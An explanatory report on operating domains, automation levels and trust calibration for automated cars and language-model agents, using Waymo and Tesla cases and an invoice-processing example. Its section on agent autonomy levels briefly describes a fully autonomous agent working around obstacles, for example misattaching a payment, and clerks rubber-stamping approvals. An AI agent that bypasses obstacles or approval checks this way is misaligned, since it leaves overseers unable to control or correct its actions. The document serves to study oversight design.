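# Deciding where a partly automated system can be trusted: operating domains, automation levels and readiness tests, from vehicles to language models

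## What it means to trust a system in one domain

A partly automated system does part of a task, or does all of it only under some conditions, and leaves people responsible for the rest. One example is a car that steers itself on a motorway while the driver watches. Another is a language model, a program that reads and writes text, drafting letters for a clerk to sign. Aviation, shipping and factory control have relied on such systems for decades, but automated driving has the most developed methods for deciding where a system may operate.

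Deciding whether to trust a system is hard because its ability varies with circumstances. The same car can drive well on dry roads and badly on flooded ones, and the same model can read a typed invoice correctly and misread a scanned one. The question of whether a system deserves trust therefore has a useful answer only for a particular domain, meaning a kind of task and the conditions around it. In practice, the people who license, buy or supervise these systems give permission for one domain at a time and widen it as evidence comes in.

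### The five parts of a usable claim

A usable claim about trust specifies the version of the system, the task, the conditions, the supervision and the standard the work must meet. Suppose a firm receives 10,000 supplier invoices a month and wants a language model to enter them in its payment system. A usable claim would be that the March release of the model, with the firm's current instructions, may enter the supplier, amount and due date of typed invoices that match a purchase order, as long as a clerk approves every payment above $5,000 and at most one entry in a hundred is wrong. "The model is good with invoices" would be too vague for the finance manager to check.

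Driving engineers already use a shorter form. The German research organisation Fraunhofer explains in *Narrow frame provides safety* that an accurate description of an automated driving feature needs both its level of automation and its operational design domain (ODD). The level is a category for how much of the driving the machine does, and the ODD is the stated conditions its makers designed it for. Fraunhofer's example is a parking feature specified as "Level 4, geo-fenced campus", which may park the car with no driver ready to take over, but only on the campus. The level and the ODD together cover the task, the conditions and much of the supervision, but they leave out the version and the standard, both of which have caused problems for robotaxis.

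Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, passed 100 million miles of automated driving in July 2025, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. On 20 August, the company released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that cars running this release sometimes stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing, because the software classed the car as being in the bus's way. Earlier versions had the same feature for making way but did not show the fault. The 100 million miles were all driven before the release, so they provided no direct evidence of how it would behave beside a school bus. Waymo had a fix on all 3,067 cars by 17 November 2025. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles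 Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA opened a query a year later into whether the fix had worked, since most of the incidents it had counted came after that date. The query is not a finding, but it means that the repaired version also needs its own evidence.

If a claim that a system is safe doesn't state the conditions it covers, people can mistake a good record on ordinary roads for a good record on all roads. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles in May 2026 because the software might slow for standing water on a higher-speed road and then drive into it. According to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), the interim remedy was to tighten the weather limits on operation and update the maps. This narrowed the conditions in which Waymo claimed the vehicles could be trusted while its engineers worked on a permanent repair.

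Tesla's Autopilot shows the danger of inadequate driver supervision. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver has to keep watching. In 2024 NHTSA concluded that Tesla's means of keeping drivers engaged were too weak for a system that operated so permissively, which left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of it and what it could do. Of 211 crashes that NHTSA analysed, 13 were fatal, killing 14 people. Outcomes were often severe when the car met something it could not detect and the driver was not paying attention, because nobody braked or steered to avoid it.

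The task is the easiest part of the domain to lose track of with a language model, because the model accepts any request in the same text box. A firm that is happy with how the model copies amounts will eventually ask it whether a contract allows a surcharge, and the model's record at copying is very little evidence that it can answer that correctly.

The school bus incidents show that people can agree on what happened and still disagree about whether the cars were good enough. Waymo reported no collisions from the fault, and before deciding on a recall its safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses improperly. Austin's school district counted 19 breaches of state and city law and asked Waymo to stop operating during school pick-up and drop-off hours. Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, followed up on that request with the company. The parties had not agreed in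 advance whether to judge the cars by collisions, by comparison with human drivers or by compliance with the law.

### Reliability, trust and reliance

Everyday talk of "trusting AI" confuses reliability, trust and reliance, which do not always go together in practice. Reliability is how often the system is right on a stated kind of case. Trust is what a person believes about that reliability. Reliance is what the person does, such as accepting the system's entry, checking it or typing the entry by hand instead.

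*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on trust between people and trust in machines. It defines trust a little more broadly, as an attitude of expecting an agent to help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. In this account, beliefs shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the person acts on that intention only if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust a machine but leave it off because switching it on takes too long.

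People can rely more on a source they trust less. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted their teachers more than AI but relied more on AI, because it was easy to reach and anonymous, and it spared them the social discomfort of asking a person. Heavy use is therefore poor evidence that a system is reliable, and *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) repeats a warning from earlier reviews against treating it as evidence. If the firm's clerks approve 98% of the model's entries, that figure measures how often they accept its work. Measuring the model's accuracy requires comparing its entries with correct ones.

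A change in trust does not reliably produce the right change in reliance. Lower trust can lead people to avoid a system altogether instead of using it more carefully, according to research that *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) cites. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes an experiment that tested three interventions against overreliance on language models. Each reduced overreliance in at least some set-ups, but they generally failed to make reliance more appropriate, and some participants grew more confident after making poor decisions about whether to rely on the model.

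### Misuse, disuse and abuse

*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) introduced the usual terms for three problems in how people use and design automation. Misuse is overreliance, which results in monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects the performance of the people working with it, so that people are left with whatever tasks the machine does not do.

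Lee and See give examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost the benefits of automation.

Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, which often arise because designers ignore the rarity of the condition the alarm is meant to detect. Suppose the invoice model also flags suspected fraud, and ten of the month's 10,000 invoices are fraudulent. The model flags all ten, and it wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones, about 100. It is right about 99% of the invoices, but ten of every eleven flags the clerk receives are false. If the clerk stops opening them, that is disuse, though it is hard to blame the clerk much for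 it.

The third term, abuse, helps to assign blame. NHTSA wrote of "foreseeable misuse" of Autopilot, and drivers did misuse it. But designing a product that needs a watchful driver and does too little to keep the driver watchful is closer to what Parasuraman and Riley call abuse, which they warned promotes both misuse and disuse. A manager who leaves one clerk to approve 10,000 entries a month on top of other duties makes the same mistake.

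### Calibrated trust

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Trusting the system beyond its ability (overtrust) leads to misuse, and trusting it less than its ability warrants (distrust) leads to disuse.

Two properties of trust, resolution and specificity, are easy to confuse. Resolution is how closely trust follows differences in a system's ability. When resolution is poor, a large change in ability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or situation. With high functional specificity, a person holds a separate opinion of each function or mode. With high temporal specificity, the opinion changes when circumstances do, as when rain starts or a supplier changes its invoice template. A clerk using a model to process invoices might notice every improvement and lapse from one release to the next,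 which is good resolution, but still hold a single opinion of it for typed and handwritten invoices, which is low functional specificity.

Permission by domain depends on people judging a system separately for each task (functional specificity), and they do not seem to do this well. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 people a simulated assistant with scripted answers. It was right 30% of the time at spotting grammar errors, 60% at planning a day's travel and 90% at answering questions about pictures. Each person did ten trials of each task, with the tasks in varying order, and saw the correct answer after each trial. For every ten points higher that someone rated the assistant's accuracy at the end of one task, their first estimate for the next task was about three points higher. Within a task, people revised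 their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence, prescribes. These estimates strongly predicted whether people let the assistant answer.

Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over of trust between tasks as an error, which seems too strict. For someone who knows nothing else about an assistant, its skill at one task is a little reason to expect skill at another. But this assistant's skill did not carry over, and people revised their trust so slowly that a wrong starting level lasted through much of a short task.

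### Why an average success rate misleads

People who form a single opinion of a system tend to judge it by something like its average performance, which is a bad guide when its ability is uneven. Suppose nine-tenths of the firm's invoices are routine and the model enters 99% of them correctly. The remaining tenth are handwritten, disputed or in a foreign currency, and it gets 70% of those right. Its overall rate is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 70% = 96.1%. A clerk who relies on that figure underrates the model by 2.9 points on routine invoices and overrates it by 26.1 points on the others. In the economic model of *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), workers who overrate an AI delegate too much, and quality suffers over a wider range of cases. Those who underrate it avoid some harmful delegation but miss some of the gains.

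Now suppose that clerks working by hand get 95% right on every kind of invoice. Judged by the average, the model wins and should have all the work. Judged group by group, it should have nine-tenths of it:

| Who enters the invoices | Wrong entries per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Clerks enter everything | 500 |
| The model enters everything | 390 |
| The model enters the routine 9,000, clerks the other 1,000 | 140 |

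The average also changes with the mix of invoices. If the difficult ones grow from a tenth of the total to a fifth, the unchanged model's overall rate drops to 93.2%, below the clerks'.

An average test score can also mislead if it understates how often users meet a system's weak spots. The economist Joshua Gans, in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), compares a system's knowledge to a bridge whose pylons stand alternately 2 and 8 metres apart, with the longer spans more dangerous. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But a walker spends 80% of the distance on long spans, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Someone with a safe limit of 6 metres would wrongly accept the bridge on the engineer's figure. In the full model, the points the system "knows" fall at random along a line of possible tasks, and a user's task lands in a gap that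 is on average twice as long as the average gap. Doubling the number of pylons halves every span but still leaves the walker on the longer ones for 80% of the way. Knowing where the pylons stand helps more, because the walker can use the short spans and avoid the long ones. Gans chose the assumptions to keep the algebra simple, and the factor of two is not an estimate for any real product. More generally, a test score applies to a user only if the test weights cases as the user's work does.

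### Who decides, and what each can see

The user decides case by case and sees little beyond the current output. In many cars the user also decides, by default, the conditions in which the system is used. Senator Markey's office complained to NHTSA in 2024 that nothing prevents drivers from switching on some assistance systems on roads their makers did not intend them for.

An employer chooses the task, the staffing and usually the standard. The invoice firm knows its own mix of work best and can measure errors for each group, but it depends on the developer to tell it when the version has changed.

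Developers see the most of how their systems behave, but they also have the most to gain if those systems are judged trustworthy. Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known school-bus event, on 22 September 2025, which had not led to a citation. Its engineers found the cause while analysing a rise in such events.

A regulator relies largely on what others report. NHTSA's school-bus investigation began with a media report, according to Michigan Public (2025). The agency reasoned that earlier incidents were likely, given that one and the two million miles that Waymo's cars were covering each week. NHTSA also doesn't approve cars before sale, since American manufacturers certify their own. Tesla certified the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, and began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an audit of the data behind the certificate the same day,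 according to its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). The public sees even less than the regulator. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) question how much anyone outside can learn from federal crash records with the details blacked out.

Insurers can set a price for covering a use or refuse to cover it, and their best information is about losses. The school-bus fault caused no collisions, so it would barely have shown up in claims records.

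The party with the best evidence is therefore the one whose claim most needs checking, and much of the procedure for granting permission exists so that someone else can examine that evidence. Each decision depends on the one before. Someone first decides how much of the task to automate, and then the conditions in which the machine may do its part. Those two choices determine how much harm an error would do, and so how reliable the system must be. Testers use that standard to decide what to look for before release, and their results show how much checking people must do afterwards. A language model has no fixed task, so someone must also decide which tasks to give it at all. Permission then expands in stages, and monitoring shows when to renew or withdraw it.

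## Levels of automation and how to choose one

Levels of automation are more useful for assigning responsibility than for grading technical progress, although many people read them as grades. Each level specifies who has to steer, who has to watch the road and who has to act when something fails.

### The six driving levels

The best-known scale is J3016, which SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers, first issued in 2014. SAE wrote the current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), jointly with ISO, the international standards body. The scale divides up the "dynamic driving task", which consists of steering, controlling speed, and watching for and responding to objects and events. The task excludes deciding where and when to travel.

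The level of a driving feature depends on four things: who steers and controls speed, who watches the road, who provides the fallback (the response when the system fails or leaves its ODD), and whether the ODD is limited.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback | ODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
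| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | A person ready to take over | Limited |
| 4, high automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Only sustained control counts towards a system's automation level. Automatic emergency braking is Level 0 because it intervenes only for a moment, and conventional cruise control is Level 0 because it does not respond to traffic. A Level 5 car would have to handle every road and all weather that a typically skilled driver can, though it could still pull over in a white-out. Božović (2026), in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*, places Waymo's robotaxis at Level 4.

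The level describes the roles the designer intended, even if people behave differently in practice. A driver who reads messages while a Level 2 feature steers is still the driver, and someone who falls asleep in a Level 3 car is still the person who is supposed to take over. SAE adds that no set of tests can conclusively establish a feature's level. The manufacturer assigns it based on what its engineers know about the design.

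### From Level 2 to Level 3

A Level 2 feature steers and controls speed but can recognise only some of what happens on the road. The driver watches for and responds to the rest, judges when it is appropriate to switch the feature on, and takes over at once when necessary. A lack of warnings does not mean the road is clear, because the system cannot warn of an obstacle it has not detected. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) lists Tesla's Autopilot, Ford's BlueCruise and Cadillac's Super Cruise among the Level 2 systems on sale.

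Driver support can look a lot like automated driving from the driver's seat. According to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, Mercedes-Benz is introducing a point-to-point driver-assistance system in the United States, starting with early access in some Californian cities in December 2026. Such a system counts as driver support as long as the driver has to watch the road, however much of the journey it handles.

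At Level 3 the system does all the driving within its ODD, and the person may stop watching. Unlike at lower levels, the system must detect everything that calls for a response and recognise, early enough for a person to take over, when it has failed or is about to leave its ODD. SAE also expects Level 3 and 4 features to prevent their own use outside the ODD, but does not expect this of Levels 1 and 2. A feature can therefore still qualify as Level 2 even if drivers can switch it on along the wrong kind of road, which Senator Markey's office complained about.

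The person at Level 3 is a "fallback-ready user", who need not supervise the system but must be able to drive and must respond to a request to take over. For example, a car driving itself through a motorway traffic jam may reach a crash where emergency workers are sending vehicles down the exit. The system then issues a request, and the person becomes the driver. The person must also notice some failures that come without a request, such as SAE's example of a broken suspension component.

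This job is hard to design for. The system must give the person "sufficient time" to respond, but SAE does not specify how many seconds that is, so the manufacturer has to find out how long someone who has been reading needs to understand a road they have not been watching. If nobody responds, the car may stop in its lane with its hazard lights on. SAE treats this as a last resort, separate from the fallback, and stopping in a live lane is worse than having a driver take over.

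### From Level 3 to Level 4

Levels 3 and 4 differ only in the fallback, but that difference means nobody in a Level 4 car has to be awake. A Level 4 system must bring the car to a minimal risk condition by itself, for example by pulling onto the shoulder, switching on the hazard lights and calling for roadside assistance. It must be able to do this whenever necessary within its ODD, except after rare catastrophic failures such as a complete loss of power. If a feature can park on the shoulder but relies on a driver where there is no shoulder, it is Level 3, and SAE does not allow it to be called a partial Level 4.

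A Level 4 feature that drives only on motorways might alert the person in the driver's seat to resume driving as the exit approaches. If that person is asleep, the car completes the fallback without them. The alert resembles the one at Level 3, but at Level 4 safety does not depend on anyone answering it.

The user also has less authority at Level 4. A Level 3 system has to hand over control as soon as the user asks, while a Level 4 system may delay, for instance in the middle of a tight bend or in a convoy with gaps too small for a human driver to manage safely.

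Under the 2021 edition, a car with nobody aboard can be Level 3 rather than Level 4, as long as a remote person stands ready to drive it. A prototype designed for Level 4 is still Level 4 while a test driver supervises it. To find out who is responsible for the fallback, a regulator therefore has to ask about the whole operation, including any staff in a remote control room.

### Ten levels, and four functions

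Scales of this kind are older than automated cars. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied people who controlled underwater vehicles and mechanical arms from a distance. Their scale runs from level 1, where the person does everything, to level 10, where the computer does everything and ignores the person. The original table filled three pages, and most later writers use a condensed version:

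| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Offers all the options |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
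| 10 | Acts without involving the person |

The middle levels of this scale differ in the kind of consent they require, a distinction that is unnecessary in J3016. If the person is away from the desk, a level 5 system does nothing, whereas a level 6 system goes ahead with the action. A manager who buys software with an "approval step" should find out which of the two it provides.

A single automation level is too coarse for a task with several stages. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed in 2000 that designers rate four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each can have a low or a high degree of automation.

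The firm with 10,000 supplier invoices a month shows why this helps. Its invoices arrive by email and may be typed, scanned or handwritten. Someone has to read the supplier, amount, due date and bank details, compare them with the purchase order, decide whether to pay, query or hold the invoice, and release the money. The firm is considering a language model that could do any of these steps. It might automate the reading and comparison almost completely, let the model recommend a decision, and leave the payment to a clerk. Calling this "medium automation" would hide that the model cannot release any money.

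Parasuraman and colleagues also proposed that designers judge a design first by its effects on people's workload, grasp of the situation, complacency and loss of skill, and then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of its errors. But Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber that models of types and levels may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. It is therefore safer to use the four functions to describe a design than to predict how operators will cope with it.

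The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has a shorter scale that sorts uses of AI into three levels: assistance to people, teaming between people and machines, and advanced automation.

### Five levels for language-model agents

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that takes actions through software tools as well as writing text. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define its autonomy as the extent to which its designers mean it to work without the user's involvement. They name five levels after the role left to the user. At the invoice firm, the levels would look like this:

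| Level and user's role | What the model does | What the clerk does |
|---|---|---|
| 1, operator | Finds a purchase order or reads out an amount on request | Plans the work, enters every invoice and pays it |
| 2, collaborator | Enters some of the invoices, such as the typed ones | Handles the others, and can edit or take over the model's work at any time |
| 3, consultant | Plans and processes the whole batch, with questions for the clerk on unclear cases | Answers the questions and requests changes, but does not take over |
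| 4, approver | Processes and pays invoices, stopping only when it is stuck or needs a sign-off, such as for payments above $5,000 | Approves or rejects |
| 5, observer | Reads, decides and pays, and works around any obstacle | Reads the log and can switch the whole system off |

Levels 3 and 4 differ in what the agent asks the clerk. If a supplier has added an unexpected surcharge, a Level 3 agent asks how the firm wants to treat it, while a Level 4 agent decides to pay it and asks only for approval. This saves time but makes it easier for the clerk to agree without thinking. Feng and colleagues list such "rubber stamping" among the open problems of Level 4.

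At Level 5 the clerk cannot correct individual payments and can only stop all of them. Feng and colleagues accept that the risks of Level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. They think it could be justified where the agent works in a closed environment, such as a simulation, or where human involvement demonstrably makes the results worse.

The scale has no equivalent of J3016's fallback column. A Level 4 car that cannot continue must put itself in a safe state, whereas a Level 5 agent that meets an obstacle keeps trying or changes its approach to avoid it. If an invoice has no purchase order number, an agent that must finish the job might attach the payment to the wrong order. The firm would have to add its own minimal risk condition, such as putting the payment on hold and sending the invoice to a clerk's queue when the model cannot match it.

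### Autonomy as a design choice

Feng and colleagues mainly argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its ability. A very able agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a less able one can have high autonomy on a simple, well-defined task. They also separate autonomy from agency, which depends on which actions the agent can take. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it can still have high autonomy if it runs all day without supervision.

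Developers can build an agent to work at different levels of automation whatever its ability, but its ability should limit which levels a careful firm accepts. The less a person checks the agent's work, the more the result depends on the agent's own accuracy.

Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates to make the choice visible to others. A developer would give a third party, such as a government institute or a non-profit evaluator, a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at a stated level and no higher. The third party would run its own private tests before issuing a certificate. The certificate would set a maximum level for one combination of model, instructions and tools in one environment, and a change to any of these could invalidate it. If the invoice firm gave its agent a new tool for editing suppliers' bank details, the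 developer would have to renew the certificate. A minor change might go through a quicker review.

The proposed test fits the claim less well. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a person helps a little more in each round until it passes, and the amount of help determines the level. An agent that passes alone counts as Level 5. But the test measures how much help the agent needs, which depends largely on its ability, and an agent that can pay invoices unaided may still be designed to wait for approval. A more useful test for a certificate that sets a ceiling would check whether any payment can go through without the required approval.

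### Three objections to levels

Critics object that a level doesn't indicate how safe a system is, and SAE agrees. J3016 imposes no requirements, and SAE warns against calling a feature unsafe because it does not meet the definition of Level 4. A level is also a poor guide to technical difficulty. In SAE's own example, driverless airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades on fixed courses behind physical barriers, while a Level 3 feature for open roads in bad weather would need far more capable technology. Feng and colleagues similarly argue that an AI agent that can earn money alone and one that needs a single click of approval to do so pose similar risks, even though their levels differ.

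The amount of checking at the invoice firm can vary widely within one level. Suppose an approval takes one minute. If the clerk must approve all 10,000 monthly payments, the work takes about 167 hours a month, roughly one full-time job. If only the 400 payments above $5,000 need approval, it takes less than seven hours. Both arrangements are Level 4, but in the second, the other 9,600 payments get no more checking than they would at Level 5.

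Another objection is that one product can work at several levels. SAE addresses this by assigning the level to whichever feature is in use. The same car might offer Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 motorway assistant, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 parking. This keeps the definitions consistent, but drivers still have to know which feature is on to know whether they can look away. Kim and colleagues describe how MEDIATOR, a European research project, tried to reduce this confusion by merging levels. The problem is worse with language models, because users enter every task in the same text box.

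The third objection is that numbered levels suggest that higher is better. SAE states that its levels are "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that they name different arrangements without ranking them. Kim and colleagues reply that people rank them anyway. Some manufacturers advertise "Level 2+", although SAE rejects fractional and qualified levels, and a Level 2+ driver has the same duties as any other Level 2 driver. Kim and colleagues also cite a survey from before the first Level 3 car reached the European market, in which 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car.

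That survey found widespread confusion but does not establish that the numbers caused it. Product names may matter as much, since Kim and colleagues also cite evidence that drivers feel less responsible when a system's name contains "auto" instead of "assist". Their own material comes from a three-hour workshop with seven experts in Europe and a selection of manuals and advertisements, so it can show how people misuse the levels but not how often they do.

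Kim and colleagues want to separate what a system can do, and where, from what the person must do. For the public, they suggest four modes without numbers: manual driving, assisted driving, supervised automation and unsupervised automation. They admit that a clearly better scheme is hard to design, and an earlier study they cite found no best wording for Levels 2, 3 and 4. Even specialists can confuse the terms. Kim and colleagues place "lane keeping assistance" at Level 1, but SAE excludes features of that name from its scale because they intervene only briefly. The feature Kim and colleagues describe keeps the car in the middle of its lane, which SAE calls lane centring.

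SAE defends J3016 by saying it is meant as a shared vocabulary. In *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (SAE International, 2021), an interview about the new edition, the speaker compares J3016 to a constitution and leaves detailed definitions to other committees. Professionals do seem to use it as a shared vocabulary. Kim and colleagues found that carmakers and policymakers use levels for general discussion, then switch to specific features and requirements when they design a car or draft a rule.

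Levels will remain in use for now. China published a new recommended national standard for them in 2026, and 11 carmakers and suppliers helped draft it, according to Sina's *自动驾驶国内新标准即将实施,对比国外标准有何不同?* (2026). ISO and SAE began work in August 2023 on a successor to their *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the international counterpart of J3016.

### Rules for choosing a level

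The objections are strongest when someone picks one level for a whole product. The firm should instead choose a level for each kind of invoice, because the model does better than the clerks on routine invoices and worse on difficult ones.

Within each kind of invoice, the level of automation should depend on how much an error would cost and whether anyone could undo it. A clerk can correct a misread due date before the firm pays, but the firm may never recover a payment to a fraudster's account. The firm can therefore automate reading and matching long before it lets the model change a supplier's bank details.

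The person must also have the time, information and practice to do the job left to them, and people are poor at supervising a machine that is nearly always right. A middle level of automation is therefore not automatically a safe compromise. If no clerk has 167 hours a month for approvals, the firm is better off giving the model fewer invoices than pretending that someone checks them all.

People should keep watching a system until something else can reliably detect the cases it cannot handle. A car must meet this condition to move from Level 2 to Level 3, and the same condition applies to a language model that reads invoices. The model can misread an amount without signaling uncertainty, so the firm should not rely on the model alone to flag its mistakes. A separate program that compares each amount with the purchase order would catch many of them.

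The limits should be in the payment system as well as in the model's instructions. If the bank will not release more than $5,000 without a clerk's code, the approval rule holds even when the model fails to follow it.

Finally, the firm should write its choice as a sentence, with the level number optional, because staff can't tell from "Level 4" alone what they need to do. The sentence might be "The model enters and pays typed invoices up to $5,000 that match a purchase order; everything else waits for Maria or her deputy, and nothing is paid if neither replies."

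## Defining where the system may operate

A level of automation divides the work between machine and person, but a separate specification, the operational design domain (ODD), defines where the machine may do its share. J3016 defines the ODD as the operating conditions in which a driving system or feature is "specifically designed to function". These include limits on place, weather and time of day, and any traffic or road features that must be present or absent.

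The ODD describes the conditions a system is designed for, which may differ from those on real streets. ASAM, a non-profit body that writes data standards for the car industry, warns against using the term for real-world conditions, which it calls the operational domain. Rain heavier than the designers allowed for puts the car outside the ODD and leaves the ODD itself unchanged. Each feature has exactly one ODD, so a motorway feature that works by day and by night has a single ODD that includes both.

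### How engineers write an ODD

Engineers start from a standard checklist of conditions so that they overlook fewer of them. Khastgir (2020), in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, set out the one that the British Standards Institution published as PAS 1883. It has three branches:

- Scenery is everything that stays in place, such as roads, junctions, tunnels, school zones and roadworks.
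- Environmental conditions are weather, fog and dust, light, and any radio or positioning signal the car needs.
- Dynamic elements are the other road users and the car itself, including its speed.

ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (ISO 34503, 2023) builds on this checklist and adds rules for writing down the operating domain. It applies mainly to Levels 3 and 4.

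Much of writing an ODD is replacing words with numbers. PAS 1883 suggests calling rain light below 2.5 millimetres an hour, moderate up to 7.6 and heavy up to 50. Writers must also give the period and area of the measurement, because a shower can be far heavier over the car than the local average. Vague wording is risky because an ODD that names a broad category allows everything in it. If it just allows "rain", it includes a cloudburst of more than 100 millimetres an hour.

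Khastgir's annex includes the ODD for a trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park, where a vehicle shared paths with pedestrians in winds of up to 15 metres a second. The annex gives this ODD both as a checklist and as text, and the two differ. The checklist allows snow and standing water at "small depths only", while the text allows both without mentioning depth. An engineer planning tests from the text could reasonably test the vehicle in deep water. The advantage of text is that it can express dependencies, such as a road type that is acceptable only when dry.

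An invented driverless taxi might have the following ODD, written in the annex's "we allow" style:

| Branch | We allow | We do not allow |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Mapped city streets with limits up to 50 km/h, traffic lights, roundabouts, wet roads | Motorways, rail crossings, icy or flooded roads, roadworks that close a lane |
| Environmental conditions | Daylight, lit streets at night, rain up to 7.6 mm an hour | Snow, fog with visibility under 200 metres, loss of the positioning signal |
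| Dynamic elements | Cars, buses, cyclists, pedestrians, animals, emergency vehicles | Own speed above 50 km/h, or above 30 km/h in moderate rain |

The ODD has to include emergency vehicles because the taxi's operator cannot keep them away. If it excluded them, the taxi would leave its ODD every time an ambulance approached.

### Permissive and restrictive statements

The specimen does not mention tunnels or hail, so whether the taxi may drive in them depends on whether the ODD is permissive or restrictive. A permissive ODD includes everything the writer has not excluded, while a restrictive one includes only what the writer has listed. ASAM points out that a permissive ODD with no lane width specified would accept lanes 1.5 metres wide, which is narrower than most cars.

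A restrictive definition is the better default for a new system, since a forgotten condition then leads to a missed trip instead of a crash. But it also requires long lists, so ASAM recommends mixing restrictive and permissive definitions, with explicit exceptions. In April 2025, ASAM released version 1.0.0 of OpenODD, a format that makes an ODD readable by software (ASAM, 2025).

In ASAM's approach, every situation must be classified as either inside or outside the operational design domain (ODD), never as "probably" inside. But the checklist behind the ODD can never be exhaustive. Although a restrictive ODD can rule out a tunnel that nobody listed, the car still needs some way to recognise that it is approaching one.

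### Detecting an exit and reaching a safe state

A draft of the international standard, ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), describes a system that detects an exit from the ODD by continuously measuring the conditions around the car in near real time and comparing them with the ODD. A map and a positioning signal show whether the car is inside its area, and other sensors measure rain and light. The limits can include a duration, such as two minutes of heavy rain, so that a brief burst does not end the trip.

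The system also has to predict when it will reach the boundary of its operating domain, early enough to act. It may then switch to a degraded mode, such as driving at 40 km/h in rain instead of 70, ask a fallback-ready user to take over, or bring the car to a minimal risk condition. The published standard does not cover detailed monitoring requirements, so each manufacturer has to work out its own.

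A driverless taxi has no driver to take over, so if rain exceeds 7.6 millimetres an hour, it might slow down, look for a legal place to stop out of traffic, park with its hazard lights on and alert the control room. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), on fully automated vehicles, calls the drive to that place a minimal risk manoeuvre. The minimal risk condition is the "stable and stopped state" at the end of the manoeuvre. Under the original text, a remote operator may request the manoeuvre and, once the car has stopped, may also request that it move to a better spot nearby at no more than 6 km/h, but may not drive it.

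A stopped car is not always safe, for example if it is in a tunnel. Regulators may be growing more careful about how they word this. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft proposal to amend WP.29/2026/137 (UNR)* (2026) records a proposal to replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" in part of a draft UN regulation with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", which is a weaker assurance of safety.

That regulation, number 185, is part of the first global rules for fully automated driving, which a UN forum adopted in June 2026, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. The United Nations (2026) told governments in July that regulation 185 will apply to every party to the underlying agreement that does not opt out. The companion technical regulation would require manufacturers to document the ODD. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026),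 a law firm's guide to the draft, manufacturers must describe geographic limits, roads, weather, lighting and other road users.

### Why roadworks are harder than city limits

An operator can check the city limits on a map and read the weather forecast before sending out any cars, but roadworks can appear between one trip and the next. PAS 1883 lists roadworks under temporary structures, along with detours, refuse collection and emergency signs.

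When conditions change suddenly, the system has less time to respond than the forecast is supposed to provide. A car that brakes at a comfortable 2 metres per second squared needs 48 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 193 metres from 100 km/h. If its cameras recognise a lane closure 100 metres ahead, a car travelling at 50 km/h has almost four seconds before it must brake, but at 100 km/h it is already too close to stop comfortably.

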